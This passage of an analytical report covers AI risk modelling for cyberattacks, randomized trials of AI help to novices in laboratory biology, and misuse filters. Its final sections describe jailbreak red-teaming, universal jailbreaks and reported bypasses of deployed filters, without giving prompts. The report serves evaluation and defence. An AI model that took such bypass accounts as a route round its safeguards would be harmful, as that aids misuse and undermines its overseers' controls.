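An analyst can use this kind of risk model to measure a mitigation by changing the numbers that the mitigation affects and recalculating the risk. In the ransomware scenario, suppose a company allows only approved programs to run, and this lowers the gang's chance of success at the execution stage from 50% to 25%. The chance of getting through all three stages falls from 31.5% to 15.8%, so the measure halves the risk. A measure that lowers the chance of success at the collection stage by the same 25 points, from 90% to 65%, leaves an overall chance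 of 22.8% and reduces the risk by only 28%. The company should therefore look first at the stages where attackers are already least likely to succeed.

For a safeguard on an AI system, the calculation has to compare gangs that get help with gangs that do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of execution to 65% and of privilege escalation to 80%. The chance for all three stages becomes 46.8%. If a safeguard denies this help to 80% of the gangs, the average chance is

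*(0.2 × 46.8%) + (0.8 × 31.5%) = 34.6%*

The safeguard removes 80% of the risk that AI added and 26% of the total risk, assuming that the gangs it blocks do not find an unprotected AI system elsewhere.

Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for safeguards by multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. An analyst has to apply this factor only to the risk that AI adds, because multiplying the whole 46.8% by 0.2 would give 9.4%, which would imply that the safeguard made companies safer than they were before AI existed.

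The percentage by which a mitigation reduces the risk may be more reliable than the dollar figures. The number of gangs and the damage per attack are the most uncertain factors, but if the mitigation doesn't change them, they cancel out when the analyst divides the total risk with the mitigation by the total without it.

However, the team estimated only how much risk AI adds. It did not calculate how much any mitigation would reduce that risk, although the method paper lists this among the main uses of such models. The team's nine risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, because determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading systems. They also leave out new defences, because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

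### A network for a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a different use of probabilities in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They object that companies' thresholds work as yes-or-no tests. A company treats a model just below the threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous, however uncertain the test was. The researchers would instead estimate the probability that an AI system has pushed a risk past a stated limit, and update that estimate as evidence arrives.

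The Berkeley proposal uses Bayesian networks. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written scam emails, and has a few possible states with a probability for each. Arrows show which nodes influence which. Murray and colleagues also store their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that can only be used to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. The Berkeley proposal includes defences as nodes and lets users start a question from any node.

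In a small invented network, the limit is a doubling of yearly losses from email fraud. Analysts think there is a 40% chance that a new AI system writes scams as well as an expert, and a 50% chance that email providers have improved their filters. They estimate a 60% chance of crossing the limit if the AI writes that well and the filters have not improved, 20% if it writes that well and the filters have improved, and 5% if it does not write that well. Combining these gives a 19% chance of crossing the limit.

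Then the system passes a writing test that expert-level systems pass 90% of the time and weaker ones 20% of the time. Bayes' rule raises the probability that it writes at expert level to

*(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%*

and the chance of crossing the limit rises to 31%. If the providers then confirm that all of them have installed the new filters, it drops to 16%. A regulator that had fixed 25% as its trigger would step in after the test and could stand down after the filters were in place. The network thus measures what a mitigation achieves, in terms of a decision that somebody has to take.

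The same arithmetic can combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues propose treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. The estimate then has less influence as real data accumulate. For example, an estimate of 30% with the weight of ten cases counts as three successes in ten attempts. If researchers later record 45 successes in 90 real attempts, the combined estimate is 48 in 100.

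*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, for which Jackson and colleagues gathered 22 specialists at a workshop, made the weaknesses clearer. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show criminals changing their emails in response to new filters and providers then changing the filters again. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly. A node that depends on ten others with two states each needs probabilities for all 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. The Berkeley group expects early networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. It offers its work as a way to build better thresholds and does not propose a definitive one.

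### Objections and replies

The workshop paper covers both approaches, and several of its co-authors, including Murray, work on such models. It raises the concern that AI systems master benchmarks faster than risk modellers can replace them. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By October 2025, the best score in the SaferAI study was 55%. Once systems can solve every task, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Risk modellers can add harder tasks, and the workshop participants welcomed open-ended tests closer to real attacks, but each new benchmark requires the few available experts to answer the questions again.

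Capabilities have also grown outside the benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The simulated experts had judged that AI would slow such attackers down. This one campaign counts against that judgement, though it does not show that the yearly damage from espionage has risen. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are a further sign that capabilities have grown. For current systems, the estimates for an AI that masters both benchmarks are probably the better guide, though they are less certain.

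A more technical objection is that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which can distort the result. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could be linked. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the number of gangs is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and each gang makes one attempt a year. If the success rate and the number of gangs vary independently, the gangs succeed 40 times a year on average, and the chance of the worst case, 90 successes, is one in four. If success attracts imitators, so that the higher success rate always occurs with the higher number of gangs, the average is 50 and the chance of the worst case is one in two.

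SaferAI's method accounts for some links between parameters. It conditions each stage on the previous one, and each draw takes all its values from the same expert, who may be pessimistic about all of them. But it does not model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. Modelling every link would mean guessing dozens more numbers, and the added uncertainty could outweigh the benefit. The workshop paper gives this as a good reason to keep the number of parameters small.

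Validation is harder because the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, whereas insurers can check a model of flood risk against decades of floods. The workshop did not settle what should count as sufficient validation, but it suggested partial checks, such as whether the most important factors stay the same when the inputs vary. A model can pass such a check and still be wrong. A better test is to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Trials in which beginners attempt a hacking task with and without AI could test a single stage this way, and SaferAI's team wants to register its predictions for such trials in advance.

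Crime statistics could test larger claims. According to Murray and colleagues, if a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and no increase appears, the estimates should be reviewed. They think one of their models predicts a rise in ransomware attacks large enough for security companies to notice. But AI systems, criminals and defences all change at once, so even a correct forecast would not prove that AI caused the rise.

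Using language models as experts makes validation even harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the estimates, and its own Cybench score was used to represent the state of the art. The workshop paper warns of circularity when the tools that estimate a risk come from the same technology as its source, and of possible bias if future systems recognise what their answers are for. It does not reject the practice, because human experts are scarce and expensive, but it calls for human oversight and for tests on questions with known answers. Agreement with nine humans does not replace those tests, because the humans could also be wrong.

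Some participants suspected that very detailed models only give a false sense of accuracy. When the data are poor, splitting an attack into more stages just adds more guesses. SaferAI replies that publishing numbers at least lets people see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one means a 20% increase and the other a tenfold one. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but regulators would need a further reason to rely on them.

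The nine scenarios cover only part of the possible harm, and Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates risks dominated by rare, very large losses. Many such models may therefore give a rough lower bound on the total harm. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but to judge from an estimate that a system is safe enough to approve, a government would need an upper bound, which no current method provides.

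Finally, two groups that model the same attack with different structures may produce results that nobody can compare. The workshop's answer was to expect several models and use the differences between them, as climate scientists and weather forecasters already do when they combine models. Two risk models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order, which is enough to choose between them. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same benchmark and language model, because they would then share the same errors.

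A common limit in dollars would be premature while estimates for a single scenario can differ tenfold. Governments could more easily agree on the inputs: a list of scenarios, the stages of each, and the exact questions to ask experts. Two national institutes could then compare their answers stage by stage and see whether they disagree about the AI, the attackers or the defences. In cybersecurity, MITRE ATT&CK already provides much of the vocabulary. The workshop paper found no equivalent catalogue for biological or chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

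## Trials of AI help with laboratory biology

Risk models for cybercrime can draw on at least some data, but biological attacks are so rare that no record can show whether AI is making them more likely. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, but such a short record is weak evidence about the risk.

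Researchers can directly measure how much AI raises a person's chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, which is one factor in the risk. They usually call this increase "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using that word as its main label because "uplift" implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### How an uplift trial works

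Researchers recruit people with similar skills, randomly assign them to two groups and give both the same task. The control group can use only the internet, while the other group can also use AI. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly, so in a large trial a clear difference in success most likely comes from the AI. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 15 of 100 with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

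The people who judge the work should not know which group produced it. The researchers should also register their main outcome before they start. A team that measures 20 outcomes can expect about one to look significant by chance, even if AI makes no difference, and could then pick that one as its main outcome.

The tasks use harmless materials but require some of the same skills as dangerous work. Researchers often switch off the AI's safety filters to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them.

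### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology.

One trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

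Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for producing a virus from its genetic code. The registered main outcome was success in all three, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who gave up, and access to AI may have influenced who stayed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically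 significant.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A trial can miss an effect that exists. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To detect a rise in the success rate from *p₁* to *p₂* with 80% power, each group needs roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and replaces the 1.96 with 1.645. Even then, each group would need about 340 people, more than four times as many as they had.

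The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect. Pilot work had suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and the internet group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

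In the main result, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of any improvement. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome would be. The result still makes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices in these conditions.

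People in the AI group were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A would-be attacker who gets further in eight weeks might succeed in sixteen, but the trial did not test that.

A pilot study at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, led its researchers to reject significance tests in studies of AI uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), they argue that these studies should describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a developer deciding whether to switch on safeguards does need one, although description is more useful for explaining a result.

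### Why the AI did not help more

The result surprised many experts because AI had done so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the trial. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that novices don't know how to get good answers from AI. For example, forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so a lack of practice with AI may not have been the main problem.

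*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the participants' chats and notebooks and points to a simpler cause, that the AI often gave wrong advice. It examines a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 (21%) went on to complete the task, which seemed to show that hands-on work was the obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 people had used a workable plan. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%.

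Some of the others might have failed at the bench even with a good plan. Still, distinguishing bad advice from poor manual skill matters for forecasting, because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. By late November 2026, no team appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

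### From uplift to risk

Uplift is only one factor in the risk, so someone still has to judge how much the risk changes with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to make that judgment.

Before seeing the results, the median respondent predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Respondents also estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results.

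Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. A standard would need this kind of conversion, but this one rests entirely on judgement. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group.

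### The developers' own trials

AI companies mostly test biological uplift on paper, which is faster and safer than laboratory work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, compared seven developers and listed one human uplift trial by Anthropic and none by the other six, although OpenAI had published one with an older model in January 2024. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic trial, which used basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that AI helped.

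Anthropic describes its newer trials in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the work fail. The later card for Claude Mythos 5 describes exercises for teams.

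| Trial | Task | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (GPT-4) | Written questions about planning | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Internet only | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Basic laboratory procedures | Two groups | Internet only | No evidence of improvement |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude 4) | Written plan for acquiring a weapon, up to two days | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | Higher scores, fewer serious errors |
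| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Written laboratory plan, 16 hours | 12 PhD biologists with the model | 6 with internet only, 10 with an older model | 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with the older model; significantly better than internet only |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Mythos 5) | Written attack scenario | Five teams of three | The teams' own ratings of the help | Moderate to high uplift at most steps; no plan without critical gaps |

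These results do not form a trend, because the task, the participants and the comparison all changed between trials. Even the most similar trials are hard to compare. People using Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, and people using its successor, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but its users had three days to finish instead of four, and each group had only ten people.

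The teams' own ratings are weak evidence of how much AI helps. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

In another exercise with Mythos 5, on a harmless problem in plant disease, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Since every team had the model, the exercise suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the time saved is based on the graders' estimate because there was no control group without AI.

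OpenAI's more recent published work mostly tests models rather than people. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a laboratory method over several rounds of experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which a newer model predicts experimental results and carries out simulated laboratory work. Such tests show what a model can do, but not whether a novice could make use of it.

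### When danger "cannot be ruled out"

Under their safety policies, companies used to conclude that a model was below the dangerous level if it scored lower than experts on tests of knowledge. Once models beat experts on most of these tests, this no longer worked, and trials were too small or too slow to replace the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic therefore switched on stronger filters for Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous. Último Segundo reported that Anthropic did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to pursue biological weapons.

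Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos Preview, writing that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes this threshold and applying the safeguards anyway. In its own trial, the company had defined a notable result as an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, and the model had not achieved it.

The precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof, because a company can omit safeguards only if a trial excludes a serious effect. Under the opposite rule, a company adds safeguards only after a trial has demonstrated uplift, so the 2025 laboratory trial would have required none. Under the precautionary rule, the models of mid-2025 would need safeguards if a doubling counts as serious, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62, but not if only a tripling counts.

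None of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview produced a complete plan, but by the arithmetic used for aircraft software, the true success rate for such people could still be as high as 22%. A company that must prove danger before acting benefits from running a trial this small, while one that must rule danger out has a reason to run a larger trial.

The main argument for precaution is that the possible losses are far larger than the cost of filters. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, raising its yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion a year in expected damage. METR points out that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed won't have them ready when it does. The reassuring result of 2025 also may not last. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's inexperience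 for protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

Critics can reply that nobody can completely rule out a danger, so the rule may keep safeguards in place whatever the evidence shows. The rule also makes work harder for researchers with legitimate questions. R&D World reports that Anthropic's public model Fable 5.1 passes flagged life-science questions to another model, Opus 5, while Anthropic gives selected US organisations fuller access by invitation only. After an update, the filters flagged harmless questions in elementary biology 85% less often.

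Both objections arise because no one has specified how large an effect a trial must exclude, and with what confidence, which "cannot be ruled out" needs to be a usable rule. Without those figures, the result depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not passed a higher threshold, on help with new kinds of weapons. But it conceded that on a very literal reading, this and many other models already give "significant help" by making researchers in this area more productive, and said it would probably revise the text.

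### What a common trial standard would have to fix

A trial can assess written plans or finished experiments, and AI has helped more with plans. A standard would have to specify which one counts, whether participants must obtain their own materials (in the 2025 trial they did not), and the pass mark. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended. They did so for technical reasons and before learning which group had done better, but another team might have kept the original mark and reported a different success rate for the same work.

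Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, but its 2026 trial used biologists with PhDs. Experts can spot bad advice and novices have more to learn, so results from one group do not carry over to the other. Paying participants also cannot give them the determination of someone planning an attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

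The control group in a trial could have the internet without AI, the tools of a fixed year, or an older AI model. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

A standard that defines a serious effect should state the starting success rate as well as the ratio of increase. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% are both a doubling, but the second adds 30 times as many successes per hundred attempts. The size of the rise that counts as serious also determines how large and expensive a trial must be. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes only about 50 people per group, compared with 430 for a rise from 5% to 10%. The 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR, was large enough to detect the larger rise but far too small to detect the smaller one. A trial that could detect the smaller rise would cost about $11 million if costs grew in proportion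 to the number of people, but probably less, since most of the costs are fixed.

Other countries need enough detail to check a trial, but some details could help an attacker. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed the 2025 trial before publication, and the team released its statistical code. For more sensitive trials, governments could publish the design and success rates and share the rest among national institutes. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to host such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million in government funding for the lab and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the companies would be helping to fund the lab, other governments would have a reason to insist on seeing the full data.

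### Changing models and a vanishing control group

The AI being tested can change during a trial. METR counts four new leading models that came out during the 2025 trial. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. Developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

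METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret quicker tests, which developers would run on every model between trials. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not help with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

Keeping the control group away from AI is a harder problem. Hong and colleagues had to block AI for 76 people, both on their devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Even so, four of the 76 reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. Control participants may also encounter AI-written web pages, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns, and no filter can reliably remove these.

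In a few years, most trial recruits may have studied with AI since school. A trial that takes it away measures how badly they cope without a familiar tool, which could make the uplift look larger than it is. Comparing each new model with the previous one avoids this problem, but errors accumulate across comparisons. If each comparison is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, a chain of three is accurate only to within a factor of 2. Small increases could also add up unnoticed, as they do when companies measure marginal risk against the latest model.

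Researchers could instead reuse an old control group. The 2025 trial recorded how 76 novices performed with almost no AI, and a later team could give new recruits the same tasks with a current model and compare the two success rates. The equipment, time limits and kind of recruit would also have to match, since any difference could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Only five of the 76 novices succeeded, so the baseline is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%. A larger control group would give later trials a more precise baseline, but recruiting one becomes harder every year.

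## Filters against misuse, and the safety case built on them

When a company cannot rule out that a model would help someone build a weapon, it mainly responds by adding filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A filter is easier to test than most safeguards, because testers can run the same attacks with the filter on and off. For several generations of filters, developers have published attack success rates, hours of expert testing, refusal rates and the amount of computing the filters use. It is much harder to work out from those figures how much risk a filter removes.

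### How the filters work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often defeat this training with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. It is the most worrying kind because a beginner attempting a complicated project, such as making a weapon, has many questions and needs reliable answers to nearly all of them.

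A filter is a separate, usually smaller AI model that scores text for danger. An input filter scores the question before the main model answers. An output filter scores the answer as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a set level.

Anthropic trains its filters using what it calls a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. The list for chemistry allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the filter learns to tell them apart. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

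The developer also chooses the score at which the filter blocks a text. With a lower cut-off, the filter stops more attacks but refuses more harmless requests. If one request in a million is dangerous and the filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 500 in every million, and about 499 of those are harmless. A filter could catch every attack by refusing everything, so its catch rate means little unless the developer reports the refusal rate too.

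### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two systems at Anthropic. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to break one of them, a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. They submitted 113 reports, none of which had answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

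The other system used less computing power and covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the same model without filters, its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%. But the human testers had not targeted this system, so quoting their thousands of hours of testing together with the low refusal rate combines results from two different systems.

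*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter of the 2025 type with three newer Anthropic designs. The first scores the question and answer together. The second has two stages: a filter that uses little computation checks everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. The third replaces the first-stage filter with a probe, a small calculation on signals that the main model already produces as it writes. The paper estimates that, for one family of open models, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate filter.

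In the table, a serious hole is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Filter system | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Serious holes found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
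| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. None of them got the system to answer all eight questions.

The final system clearly needs less compute, but the gain in security is less certain. If it had been as vulnerable as the 2025 type, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which suggests a fall of 87%. Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement for the 2025 type was 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third.

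Anthropic ran both studies and sells the filtered models. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack, within reach of a well-resourced adversary, that got 92–100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed filter, while the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

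Outside researchers working with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, have also compared companies using a single set of attacks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects. They then repeated the test with 500 combinations chosen by experts.

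| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost of finding a jailbreak is a promising unit for a common standard because it can be compared across companies. Timm and colleagues propose their test only as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks protection that other companies already use. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a determined specialist.

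The studies also define a universal jailbreak differently. Cunningham and colleagues require answers to all eight of their questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, whereas Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in one subject. An attack could meet one definition and not the other, so a standard would need a single definition before anyone could compare counts of universal jailbreaks.

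### Why a success rate is not a reduction in risk

The share of attacks that worked fell from 86% to 5%, but this 94% reduction applies to one particular list of attacks and does not measure the reduction in risk. Sharma and colleagues built that list from attacks they knew would work on a model with no safeguards. They also tried a sample of the human testers' prompts on a model with refusal training but no filters, and only 14% worked. With input and output filters, the rate fell to 0.5%. The two experiments used slightly different models and grading, but much of the difference between 86% and 14% probably comes from the choice of attacks.

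Real attackers choose their own combinations of jailbreak techniques. In the FAR.AI test, 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those that experts chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Attackers can also keep trying until something works, share what they find, or switch to a company with weaker filters.

The harm from each successful attack also varies, because getting past a filter can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks. A beginner would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. A standard should not rely on this effect, though, because the 2026 attack on Anthropic's deployed filter made the model's answers almost no worse.

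To illustrate how a partial success might limit harm, Sharma and colleagues imagined a project with many steps, in which an attacker gets a detailed answer for each step 60% of the time and only partial information otherwise. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which would not be true for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because the same method would work at every step. The steps may also differ in difficulty. In the 2025 test, attackers got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so an attacker's prospects depend on which answers the project requires.

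A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when nobody has agreed how to judge the harm from bypassing a filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government put export controls on it and on the related but less restricted Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days.

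Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the bypass therefore gave attackers little that was new. Anthropic had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the bypass only let through requests within this safety margin. After retraining, the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure covers only one technique that the company already knew about. The retrained filter also flagged more harmless coding requests.

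Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has started drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

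These criteria come closer to measuring risk than a success rate does. But a developer could score low on the criterion about existing tools simply because competitors' models are equally unprotected, which is the familiar problem with marginal risk.

Layers of safeguards can fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that two filters of the same type tended to make similar mistakes, so combining them helped only modestly. A filter and a probe shared fewer mistakes and worked better together.

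The software around a filter can fail too. One report in the 2025 test looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a fault that let some text through after the filter had correctly flagged the answer. A standard should therefore require tests of the complete product.

Any measured rate also goes out of date, partly because each new model may have different weaknesses. Timm and colleagues found that the ten expert-chosen universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A certificate for a filter would therefore need an expiry date, and a new model would need its own tests.

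### Where the safety case comes from

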